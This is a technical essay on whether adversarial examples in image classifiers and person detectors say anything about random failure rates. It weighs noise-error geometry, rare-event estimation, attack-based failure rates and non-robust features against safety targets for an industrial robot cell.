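Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, report that networks vulnerable to a simple attack can seem stable under much larger random disturbances. They trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and the attack fooled the networks on roughly 90% of the test pictures they had classified correctly. The researchers then tested each vulnerable picture with 2,000 random disturbances, each five times the size of the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error in only 2.6% of these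 pictures. With disturbances ten times the size of the attack, the share rose to 41%. For a network trained on ImageNet, the share at ten times the size of the attack was only 2.5%.

The formula predicts even fewer errors than this. In a CIFAR-10 picture, a random disturbance ten times as large as the distance to a flat boundary crosses that boundary about once in 70 million attempts. With 2,000 attempts per picture, practically none should have failed, and 41% did. Two pictures that Sutton and colleagues describe in detail allow a closer check:

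| Picture | Size of the random disturbance | Share that caused an error | Distance by the flat-boundary formula | Distance of the successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 19.41 | 4.15% | 0.61 | 1.94 |
| Aeroplane | 3.92 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The attack moved each picture along a single calculated direction, so it probably missed nearer errors. The boundary may also curve towards the pictures in places. Either way, the result is not evidence against Ford and colleagues, because the networks erred in noise more often than expected from the attack distances. Sutton's group uses much the same geometry to argue the other way round, that random testing may not reveal a nearby adversarial example.

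Studies disagree on how much training with noise protects against attacks. Ford and colleagues saw moderate gains. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial task with practically unlimited training data and found that noise training removed most adversarial errors. The effect was similar to the 90% reduction they got by allowing only realistic changes, and the remaining errors were mostly hard cases for people as well. Sutton and colleagues found hardly any benefit. With strong noise in training, the share of vulnerable pictures fell from 87% to 74% for aeroplanes and cars but rose from 90% to 98% for birds and cats, and the networks also became less accurate. The benefit may depend on how much training data covers the noisy space around each picture, and no factory will have an unlimited supply.

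The average gain from adversarial training on common disturbances has not appeared in every study either. In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023), an adversarially trained network lost 6.3% in accuracy on average over 15 disturbances, and fog was again the worst. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that robustness to one type of random noise does not usually carry over to other types. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that robustness did not necessarily grow with the size of the network or its training set.

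Ford, Zhang and Sutton's groups all worked with classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. A person detector examines many positions in a frame, and one detection is enough to stop the robot. The isoperimetric inequality applies unchanged to the detector, but we would need to measure how close the detector's clean frames lie to the flat-boundary line.

### From added noise to ordinary pictures

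A safety engineer cares less about added noise than about the operational profile. Several researchers have looked for a theorem that connects adversarial examples directly to errors on ordinary pictures. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved one for a simple artificial dataset, where the error rate alone limits the average distance to the nearest error. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) generalises the idea to every *concentrated* distribution, meaning one in which nearly all inputs lie close to any set that contains a fair share of them. If a fair share of inputs are errors, nearly every input is therefore close to an error.

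If pictures from a factory were concentrated in this sense, any detector with a noticeable miss rate would be easy to attack, however it was trained. The pictures that researchers have examined are not concentrated in this way. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration was not the only reason for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. Prescott and colleagues later looked for a set containing 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, about the error rate of a good classifier, with as few other pictures as possible close to it. Even when each colour value could change by up to 8/255, the best set they found and the pictures within that distance of it made up only 6.3% of the total. A classifier with exactly these errors would withstand attacks of that size on more than 93% of pictures. Such a classifier is geometrically possible, but nobody knows whether any training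 method could produce it.

According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), these estimates misjudge the realistic limit because they leave out what the pictures show, so the errors of the ideal classifier may look nothing like those of a trained one. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) mentions that the theorems may also fit photographs badly, because the theorems need many dimensions and natural images probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Sensor noise varies independently, or nearly so, in every pixel, so this second objection applies to the argument from ordinary test errors but not to the argument from noise. An error rate measured on noisy copies of one frame implies that the detector has adversarial examples for at least half of those copies, whereas a miss rate measured on people who walk into the cell does not by itself imply that it has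 any.

### Error rates as low as a safety target

Suppose a developer improves the detector until its error rate in noise is 10⁻⁷, the same number as the limit for PL e. Only the sizes of the two numbers can be compared, because the error rate is a probability per noisy picture and the limit is a frequency per hour. For a CIFAR-10 picture and σ = 0.1, the formula gives the following distances.

| Noise error rate | Distance to the nearest error | How much closer than a typical noisy copy |
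|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.23 | 24 times |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 15 times |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 | 11 times |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.60 | 9 times |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.79 | 7 times |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of a hundred thousand, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, moves the nearest error less than two and a half times as far away. Its distance is then 0.52, still only about a tenth of the typical noise distance of 5.54. Spread evenly across the image, a change of that size is 2.4 steps out of 255 per value, well within the eight steps that experimenters commonly allow an attacker. Moving the nearest error out to 5.54 would require an error rate of around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

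These distances are upper limits for noisy copies under any training method, but only predictions for the clean picture, where a network whose boundary is far from flat, as the MNIST network's was, may do better. In a similar calculation for very strong noise (σ = 0.6), Ford and colleagues find that the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the nearest error more than 5 away. On ImageNet, even a change of 5 is barely visible.

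The contrast is greater still in a frame from an industrial camera. With three million values, noise of σ = 0.1 typically moves the frame by 173, but at an error rate of 10⁻⁷ the nearest error is still only 0.52 away, more than 300 times closer. An attacker could not spread such a small change over the whole frame, because it would come to less than a tenth of a step per value and an ordinary eight-bit image would round it away. The attacker would have to concentrate it in some of the pixels.

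A detector can therefore have a very low error rate in noise and still have adversarial examples close to almost every frame. Some improvements lower only the error rate. Suppose the plant installs better lamps and the noise in the camera image falls from σ = 0.1 to 0.05. With a flat boundary at a distance of 0.52, the noise error rate drops from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻²⁵, low enough for the designer to ignore this cause of misses. But the boundary has not moved, so an attacker who can change the pixels needs exactly the same alteration as before.

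## Does an adversarial example imply a high random failure rate?

An engineer can't work out how often the network errs by chance from knowing only that an attack works and how small the alteration is. Ford and colleagues argue from an error rate to a nearby error. To reverse that argument, the engineer would also have to know the size and shape of the error set around the error the attacker found.

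### One distance, many rates

Suppose the nearest error to a CIFAR-10 picture is at a distance of 0.2, and we add noise of σ = 0.1. If the boundary is flat, the network misclassifies 2.3% of the noisy copies. If the only errors nearby instead form a ball with a radius of 0.01, a noisy copy can land in the ball only if each of its 3,072 values is within 0.01 of the corresponding value at the ball's center. For a single value this happens at most 8% of the time, so for all of them the probability is at most 0.08³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³³⁷⁰.

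Even this is far too high, because it allows for a whole cube around the ball. Multiplying the ball's volume by the density of the noise at its centre gives a closer figure:

$$\mu_{\text{ball}} \approx \frac{1}{(n/2)!}\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)^{n/2} e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here *r* is the radius, *d* the distance from the picture to the ball's centre and *n* the number of values. The result is around 10⁻⁷⁷⁶⁴. Random testing would practically never hit the ball, but an attacker who knows its location needs to alter the picture no more than with the flat boundary.

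A tiny ball is an extreme case, but an adversarial example doesn't imply a high random failure rate for less contrived shapes either. All the error sets in the table have their nearest point at 0.2.

| Error set near the picture | Noise error rate at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Everything further away than 0.2 | practically 100% |
| Everything beyond a plane | 2.3% |
| Only a layer 0.01 thick behind that plane | 0.5% |
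| A corner where 10 planes meet at right angles | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A corner where 100 planes meet at right angles | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| A ball with a radius of 0.01 | about 10⁻⁷⁷⁶⁴ |

A fair share of the noise still falls in the thin layer because the layer extends without limit in every other direction. In the corners, the network errs only if a change moves the picture far enough in 10 or 100 separate directions at once. Random noise rarely does this, but an attacker can do it with a single small change.

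The isoperimetric inequality does allow one deduction from distances to rates. Solved for the error rate μ, it becomes

$$\mu \leq \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *m* is the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. If somebody could prove that at least half of the noisy copies have no error within 0.52, the noise error rate at σ = 0.1 would be at most 10⁻⁷. Distance therefore limits the rate from above only. Finding an error close by weakens that upper limit and puts no lower limit in its place.

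### The flat boundary in reverse

If the error set were close to a half-space, the engineer could calculate the failure rate from the attack distance. The previous measurements seem encouraging, since the flat-boundary formula predicted the distance to within about a third for the three pictures that Ford's group describes in detail. The next table uses the same formula in reverse to calculate a rate from the distance that the attack found. The last two rows show the pictures from Sutton and colleagues, with their random disturbances treated as Gaussian noise of the same typical size.

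| Picture | Rate calculated from the attack distance | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph mistaken for a frog | 0.0035% | 0.21% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, any error | 0.8% | about 1.7% |
| Panda mistaken for a miniature poodle | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 0.0000015% | 4.15% |
| Aeroplane | 0.0000018% | 0.2% |

The calculated rate is nine times too high for the poodle, 60 times too low for the frog, and too low by a factor of almost three million for the cat. The formula is tolerable for estimating the distance from the rate but bad for estimating the rate from the distance, because the rate depends so steeply on the distance. Near a rate of 10⁻⁷, which is in the range that matters for safety targets, if the true distance is a tenth shorter than the one the search found, the true rate is 14 times the calculated one.

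Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of images. In a slice through a clean image, an error found by random noise, and an error found by attack, the two errors often lie in one connected region with a nearly straight boundary. In a slice through a clean image and two random errors, the boundary does not appear to come near the clean image. A slice shows only two of 3,072 dimensions, so it can support the half-space model but hardly establish it. The network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits is a known exception to this model.

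A successful attack may still be weak evidence of a sizeable error region, because the usual search follows the slope of the network's confidence, and a tiny, isolated region would probably give it no slope to follow. But a "sizeable" region could correspond to most of the rows in the first table, from 2.3% down to 10⁻³⁸.

### Errors in noise, errors in the camera, misses at work

The error rate in simulated Gaussian noise, the error rate under the camera's real noise, and the miss rate over the operational profile are easy to confuse. The designer of the robot cell needs the miss rate, even if the noise error rates are correct, because only the miss rate enters a PFH, once the tester has converted it into misses on demand.

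A detector's miss rate in simulated noise can differ enormously from its miss rate in use. Suppose the frame showing a standing worker has a flat decision boundary at a distance of 0.2. In simulated noise of σ = 0.1, the detector misses the worker in 2.3% of copies of the frame. In good light, the real camera's noise is perhaps σ = 0.02, about five steps out of 255, and if it is Gaussian, the detector misses this worker in a fraction 8 × 10⁻²⁴ of frames. But if a box hides one entrant in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the probability of a miss on demand is still about 10⁻⁴, far above the limit for PL d. The distance an attacker must shift the image, 0.2, does not depend on how often people carry boxes.

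Real noise isn't Gaussian either, and its structure can matter more than its size. The ordinary network for handwritten digits got 97% right in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, but only 63.3% when Ford's group kept just the part of the noise in the 100 directions in which pictures of digits vary most. Removing the rest reduced the noise's typical size from about 8.4 to 3, but the network made about twelve times as many errors.

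Camera noise is stronger in bright pixels than in dark ones, and some sensors add faint stripes along whole rows. If the stripes stay the same from frame to frame, they can cause a miss that lasts through a person's entire entry into the cell. The developer can measure errors under such noise by filming a dummy in the cell for a few hours. The result applies only to that dummy in that pose, so it is not a miss rate over the operational profile.

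### How to estimate a very small error rate

*Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that a network stays right when a random disturbance changes its input. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring the opposite, the probability of an error, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses their definition. It needs a distribution of inputs *p* and a function *s* that is zero or higher whenever the network errs. For the detector, *s* could be the confidence threshold for reporting a person minus the highest confidence that the network gives to any person in the zone. The probability of an error is then

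$$\mathcal{I} = P_{X \sim p}\big(s(X) \geq 0\big)$$

Traditional verification checks whether this probability is exactly zero. A successful attack shows that it isn't, but not how large it is. In principle, *p* could be the operational profile, which would make 𝓘 the per-frame miss rate. In practice, the method needs millions of inputs on demand. A computer can produce them by randomly changing a stored picture, but nobody can produce real images of people entering a factory that way. Webb and colleagues therefore used random changes spread evenly over a small cube around one picture in their image experiments.

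The simplest way to estimate an error rate is plain *Monte Carlo sampling*, which means drawing many inputs and counting the errors. The relative uncertainty of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of errors counted. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁷ to within 10% therefore takes about a hundred errors, which requires about a billion inputs.

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* estimates the failure probability in stages. The tester draws 10,000 random inputs and calculates *s* for each. Even if none is an error, the tester keeps the tenth with the highest values, which are the closest to being errors. The lowest value among these becomes the first level, which a random input reaches with a probability of about 10%. The tester then copies the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would fall below the level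 or leave the permitted neighbourhood. The tester again keeps the tenth with the highest values and repeats the process until the level reaches zero and the kept inputs are errors. Each round contributes a factor of one tenth, so seven rounds give a probability of about 10⁻⁷.

With 1,000 steps per copy, each round takes ten million runs of the network. Estimating an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ then takes about 200 million runs, whereas plain sampling would need 10²².

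Webb's group tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already checked 500 properties of this network with formal proofs and found that 172 could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took three minutes and missed the eight rarest. On image classifiers with up to two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough to compare the two.

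In one experiment, researchers trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. During training, they tracked how often random changes caused errors, measuring rates down to e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) and treating anything rarer as zero. The training also made errors rarer for random changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, errors became more common again after about 20 passes through the training data.

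The ball with a probability of 10⁻⁷⁷⁶⁴ lies far below that cut-off, so the method would return a rate of zero for it. Webb and colleagues accept this and write that where an effective adversary exists, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than how common such inputs are.

Splitting gives a statistical estimate, whereas *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range. Its method divides the input space into regions, proves that some contain only safe inputs and others only unsafe ones, and further divides the undecided regions that hold the most probability. If the proven safe regions hold 99.9% of the probability and the proven unsafe ones 0.02%, the error rate must lie between 0.02% and 0.1%. The guarantee depends on the assumed input distribution being correct, and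 this assumption is often the weakest part. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for disturbances whose distribution is unknown.

All this concerns the neighbourhood of one picture. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) considers the probability of a correct answer in a random neighbourhood, which also depends on the population of pictures. It argues that even counting the pictures whose neighbourhoods are proven safe gives only a statistical estimate of how the network will perform on the next picture. For the robot cell, that estimate would again depend on a representative sample of entries.

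### Networks that every attack defeats

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the two measures differ in practice. The table covers a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The random changes to each colour value are spread evenly up to the stated limit, where 0.03 is nearly 8 of 255 steps. The last three columns count only pictures that the network classifies correctly when unchanged.

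| Training | Pictures still right under attack | Errors in random changes up to 0.03 | Errors in random changes up to 0.12 | Pictures with an error rate above 1% at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 10.2% |
| With random noise | 0.0% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 5.1% |
| Adversarial | 46.3% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |

The attack makes the ordinary network fail on every picture, but for about nine in ten of the pictures the network normally gets right, at most 1% of random changes cause an error. The attack results also do not distinguish the first two networks, although one errs almost three times as often as the other under small random changes.

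Adversarial training scores best in every column, but the columns leave out the pictures that a network gets wrong even before they are changed. These make up 5% of pictures for the ordinary network and 16% for the adversarially trained one. If the networks still get them wrong after small random changes, the ordinary network errs on about 7% of all slightly changed pictures and the adversarially trained one on about 17%. A person in the robot cell is equally at risk whether or not the detector would also have missed them in a cleaner image. A manufacturer who chooses the detector that best resists attacks, or even the one with the best probabilistic robustness, might therefore end up with one that misses more people.

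### A failure rate measured by attack

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, connect attacks directly to safety integrity levels. They argue that dust, lens flare, poor light or a failing sensor can accidentally produce the same disturbances as an attacker. The failure rate under attack would then be an upper bound on the real failure rate in bad conditions. They think a direct test would need 10⁷ to 10¹² images, whereas testers could estimate this bound from far fewer.

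The researchers tested hundreds of combinations of eight attacks, a range of defences and their settings on two reference networks, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a smaller network for MNIST. They measured accuracy on 10,000 unaltered pictures and attacked 100 others, allowing only a few iterations per attack. One attack, limited to a change of one byte, fooled the networks on 80% of the pictures. No defence helped against all the attacks, and every defence reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

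Meyers and colleagues define the failure rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the computing time in seconds. They place the true rate between 10⁻⁴ per second, the rate on unaltered pictures, and 10⁻¹ (MNIST) or 10² (CIFAR-10) per second, the rate under attack. SIL 3 in continuous operation allows at most about 10⁻¹¹ per second, so they conclude that every configuration they tested fails by a wide margin.

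Their upper bound has a sound core. If random disturbances stay within a distance ε, they can cause errors only in pictures that have an error within ε, so

$$\text{average error rate within } \varepsilon \;\leq\; \text{share of pictures with an error within } \varepsilon$$

The failure rate under attack is not an upper bound on misses over the operational profile. It would be one only if the search found every error that exists and nothing worse than a small disturbance happened in use. Meyers and colleagues note that their attacks are not provably optimal and may underestimate the failure rate. In use, dust on the lens may change the image by far more than one byte per value. The detector that has trouble with trolleys would score perfectly under attack and still miss one entrant in fifty.

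Even if an attack's success rate were an upper bound on the random failure rate, it could show that a detector is good enough only if it lay below the target. If it lay above, the actual rate could be on either side of the target. The attack on Zhang's ordinary ResNet succeeds on 100% of pictures, and no error rate can exceed 100%. Rejecting a network takes a lower bound, which for the two networks comes from their error rates on unaltered pictures, 0.04% and 0.17%. At four entries an hour, a detector that missed 0.04% of entrants would have a failure rate 1,600 times the limit for PL d, and no attack is needed to find this out. Meyers and colleagues similarly write that the gap between their two estimates hardly matters, because both are far outside the standards.

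The tester also could not use this method to approve a good network with so few pictures. If every attack had failed on all 100, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of pictures are vulnerable. Lowering that bound to one in four million would take the same 12 million trials as before.

The unit, failures per second, is also a problem. A rate of 10² per second is 360,000 failures an hour, but people enter the robot cell only four times an hour. The calculation assumes that the network receives a new picture as soon as it has finished the last. As the researchers note, faster hardware then raises the failure rate, because the network processes more pictures and fails on more of them. In the cell, a faster computer does not make people enter more often, and it may even help because it can examine more frames before the deadline. A defence that only doubles the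 computing time halves the calculated failure rate without correcting any answers. Meyers and colleagues report that most of the improvement from their defences came from the longer computing time.

The lower end of their range has a different problem. An accuracy of 99.96% means four errors in 10,000 pictures, which corresponds to 10⁻⁴ errors per second only if the network spends four seconds on each picture. Their limits for functions that act on demand also appear to be the IEC 61508 probabilities of failure per demand divided by 3,600, as if those probabilities were hourly rates.

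Meyers and colleagues advise against treating the attack figure as an absolute failure rate, but consider it reliable for comparing models. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), develops this use into a measure that predicts how a network will perform under attack, so that developers can discard vulnerable designs early. For a person detector, such a comparison could narrow the choice to a few candidates before anyone starts recording entries.

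## Do adversarial examples reveal a weakness that no failure rate captures?

A detector that every attack defeats may still miss very few people, so an engineer who distrusts it because of those attacks needs an argument that does not depend on its failure rate. There are three serious arguments of this kind: the detector may recognise people by patterns that have little to do with people, attacks may expose a kind of error that ordinary tests never sample, and safety engineers do not normally leave a reproducible error in a program just because it is rare.

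### Patterns that nobody can see

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attacks work because they change patterns that really do help to predict the right answer. A *feature*, in their terms, is any number *f*(*x*) that one can calculate from an image *x*, scaled so that it averages zero. Let *y* be +1 if the image shows a person and −1 if it does not. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as *y*:

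$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

Here 𝔼 stands for the average over all images. The feature is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images but not on attacked ones. The outline of a head and shoulders is probably robust. A faint texture that changes thousands of pixels very slightly may predict a person just as well, but an attacker can erase it without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind of feature.

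To show that such features exist, the researchers altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing network put it in the wrong class, then labelled the picture with that class. For example, if the network now classified a picture of a dog as a cat, they labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures, which look mislabelled to any human, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

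| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with the right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If the rule turns dogs into cats, every training picture labelled "cat" visibly shows a dog, so a network that learned from the visible animal would call dogs cats. Yet the new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from the invisible alterations, and the same patterns must also occur in pictures of real cats. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers independently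 reproduced the effect.

The detector in the robot cell may likewise find people partly by the weave of the plant's overalls, or by the way the camera's software sharpens a moving edge. Its measured miss rate is then correct as long as these patterns accompany people. Nobody has written that condition down, because nobody can see the patterns. If the camera fails and the plant installs a newer model that smooths out fine texture, the foreman sees the same picture as before, but the detector's miss rate may change. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, lists lenses, image filters and buffering among the elements that can differ between training and use.

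Not every adversarial example fits this account. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels, because the alterations had added faint traces of visible features to the pictures. He found no sign of this in the version with the fixed rule. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built alterations that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way, still classify the pictures correctly. A network trained on these altered pictures classified only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on pictures altered by the usual attack. Such alterations contain nothing useful and exploit a flaw in one network.

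Nakkiran also showed that labelling errors can produce such flaws. He trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, using 10,000 pictures, a tenth of them wrongly labelled. A simple rule for this task withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel, but once the network had fitted the pictures almost perfectly, wrong labels included, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its answer. Stopping the training early avoided the problem. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), Ilyas's group accepts that both kinds of adversarial example exist and explains that it meant only that removing the bugs will not be enough.

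Which kind of flaw the detector has matters for a person walking through a cell. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked pictures. The network still gave the attacker's answer 95% of the time after the usual attack, but it returned to the right answer in 86% of cases when the alterations were of Nakkiran's type. A walking person's image shifts from frame to frame in a similar way, so a flaw of Nakkiran's type would probably cause at most a brief miss, while a miss that comes from a feature could last. Crawford and colleagues also found that very small alterations exploit such bugs in a sizeable share of cases, and that larger ones mostly change features. The smallest alterations may therefore be the least useful to a safety engineer for assessing persistent misses, even though they look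 the most alarming.

The features themselves may be less foreign than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A detector that reacts to the edge of a sleeve is using something that belongs to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful outside the setting in which Ilyas's group tested them. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

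The best reply for a factory is that a feature counts as non-robust if it fails under the worst change an attacker can choose, and in ordinary operation nobody is choosing the worst change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the same point, that susceptibility to tiny attacks does not imply brittleness under other changes. A pattern may accompany people in one hall for ten years even if an attacker can erase it in a millisecond. The owner can help to keep the pattern stable without knowing what it is, by keeping the same camera model, camera software, lamps and overalls, and by repeating the test whenever one of them changes. These measures do not work for visitors, who wear their own coats.

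### Does resistance to attacks predict resistance to change?

If attacks exploit patterns that disappear when conditions change, detectors that resist attacks should also cope better with fog, blur or new lighting. The most direct evidence comes from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes 61 object detectors. Across these detectors, the worst result under attack did not correlate with the worst result under a range of simulated disturbances of medium strength. Detectors that did well on ordinary images, however, also tended to do well on disturbed ones.

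This is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds. The detectors failed almost completely under some kinds of simulated motion blur and fog, so their worst scores were all very low. The researchers write that such scores allow hardly any conclusion, though they report consistent findings with average scores. They also lacked the computing power to attack at least one of the detectors that coped best with disturbances, and all the disturbances for detectors were synthetic. For 76 networks with a related task, labelling every pixel of an image, they found a positive but not strong correlation, and only for attacks limited by straight-line distance. The other attacks made nearly all of these networks fail, so the scores varied too little to show a correlation.

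Theory also gives no reason to expect a simple link. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied simple classifiers that can use two features. One feature always matches the right answer, while the other usually matches it in the training data but not in later use, like the water in the background of most pictures of water birds. In the robot cell, these might be the shape of a body and a yellow vest, which 95% of the people in the training images happen to wear. Training on attacked data can make the classifier rely less on the vest if vests and people are only moderately correlated or if body shape is easier to recognise. If nearly everybody wears a vest and the vest is easier to recognise than the body, the same training can make the classifier rely on the vest more. Defending the detector against attacks would then make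 it more likely to miss a visitor without a vest. These results come from mathematics and artificial data, not from images.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit outside vision. In the earlier experiments with image classifiers, adversarial training improved performance on noisy images but worsened it on foggy ones.

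So neither manufacturers nor sceptics can use a detector's score under attack to predict whether it will cope with changed conditions, such as new lamps. The benchmark suggests that ordinary accuracy is a better guide, but someone would still have to test the detector under the new lamps.

### Mistakes on easy pictures

Kindermans and Staats asked whether the errors that attacks find resemble the errors that tests find. Nobody can say exactly where one class of photographs ends and another begins, so they invented a task where a computer can. Each 60-by-60-pixel picture shows a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from 1,200 numbers and calculates the right answer. The researchers changed these numbers until the curve gained or lost a crossing, which let them estimate how far each picture was from the true boundary between the classes.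 A curve that almost touches itself is close to that boundary, and one with a big open loop is usually far from it.

A network trained on 66 million such pictures classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases, with 53% of them within the smallest distance from the boundary that the researchers measured, compared with 6% of all pictures. The researchers then attacked the network by changing pixels in ways that are very hard to spot, and accuracy dropped to 12.9%. These new errors did not cluster near the boundary, and the attack worked about as well on curves with an obvious crossing as on difficult ones.

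This result is clear evidence for engineers who distrust the failure rate. In testing, the network failed on inputs that people also find difficult, but the attack showed that it can fail on almost any input. Even a perfect estimate of the test error, 1.25%, would not have revealed this vulnerability.

Kindermans and Staats then repeated the attack but changed only the 1,200 numbers, and recalculated the right answer each time. Every altered picture was therefore still a drawing of a curve and stayed on what researchers call the *data manifold*, the set of pictures that the program can draw. The most effective attack of this kind left 94.8% of the answers right, so the share of errors fell from 87% to about 5%. The pictures that still caused errors were closer to the true boundary than typical pictures. Larger changes did not help the attacker, because they often changed the right answer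 too or made the curve easier to classify.

The reduction confirms that the two kinds of error differ, but it also makes the difference less worrying. If nearly all the inexcusable errors lie off the manifold, they occur in pictures that the program never draws, so a failure rate for drawn curves should exclude them. Similarly, in the robot cell, an attacker who alters pixels between the camera and the network creates images that the camera would not deliver. The designer can guard against that attacker by protecting the cable, and the failure rate is unaffected.

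How far these results apply to a real camera depends on what images it can produce. The drawing program adds no noise, so a single stray speck takes a picture off its manifold, whereas every frame from a factory camera contains noise. Training on noise largely repaired the network but worked less well on larger images. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels and doubled the size of the attack to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell from 92.8% to 88.5%. They do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, and an industrial frame has hundreds of times as many values. They also consider it extremely hard to tell whether a given photograph is on the manifold, and defences that depend on doing so have a poor record. The designer therefore can't rely on a filter to reject images that the camera could not have produced.

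When a person wears a shirt with an adversarial patch printed on it, any image a camera records of them is on the manifold, however unusual, because it shows a real scene.

An "excusable" error doesn't help the person in the cell either. A worker with only one boot showing behind a trolley is the equivalent of a curve that almost touches itself. A human looking at the frame might miss the worker too, but the robot arm is just as dangerous. Real detectors also make inexcusable errors on their own manifold. Of the three groups of critical cases in the Fraunhofer project, only partly hidden people are near the boundary between "person" and "nobody". Someone tying a shoe in plain view or wearing a fire protection suit is not near it. The network with the curves had learned from 55 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains. When Kindermans and Staats trained it on about 33,000 instead, it got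 only 89% of new pictures right.

### When one counterexample is enough

Suppose a tester finds that a conventional safety program ignores the stop signal if two sensors report within the same thousandth of a second. This might happen once in a century, but the developers would still be expected to correct it. The fault will return whenever its condition does, and it shows that they misunderstood their own program and may have misunderstood other parts of it. They also can't know that the fault is rare until they find what triggers it. The argument is that the same engineers should not accept a network that misses a clearly visible person after a minute change to the image, just because nobody has seen it happen in the plant.

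Burton and colleagues' notation makes it possible to say exactly when this follows. They describe a safety requirement as a contract. *A*(*i*) means that input *i* meets the stated assumptions about use, and *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) means that the model *M* gives an answer for *i* that meets the safety guarantee. In the strict version, the guarantee holds for every permitted input:

$$\text{for all } i \text{ with } A(i):\quad G(i, M(i))$$

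One permitted input with a wrong answer breaks this contract, and an attack is simply an efficient way of looking for one. The other version requires only that the guarantee holds often enough:

$$P\big(G(i, M(i)) \,\big|\, A(i)\big) > \text{target}$$

A single counterexample cannot refute a claim that only limits the failure rate. Burton and colleagues use this kind of claim for pedestrian recognition. Their requirements include a maximum percentage of missed pedestrians per frame, as well as the smallest size in pixels and the greatest degree of concealment at which the network must still recognise people.

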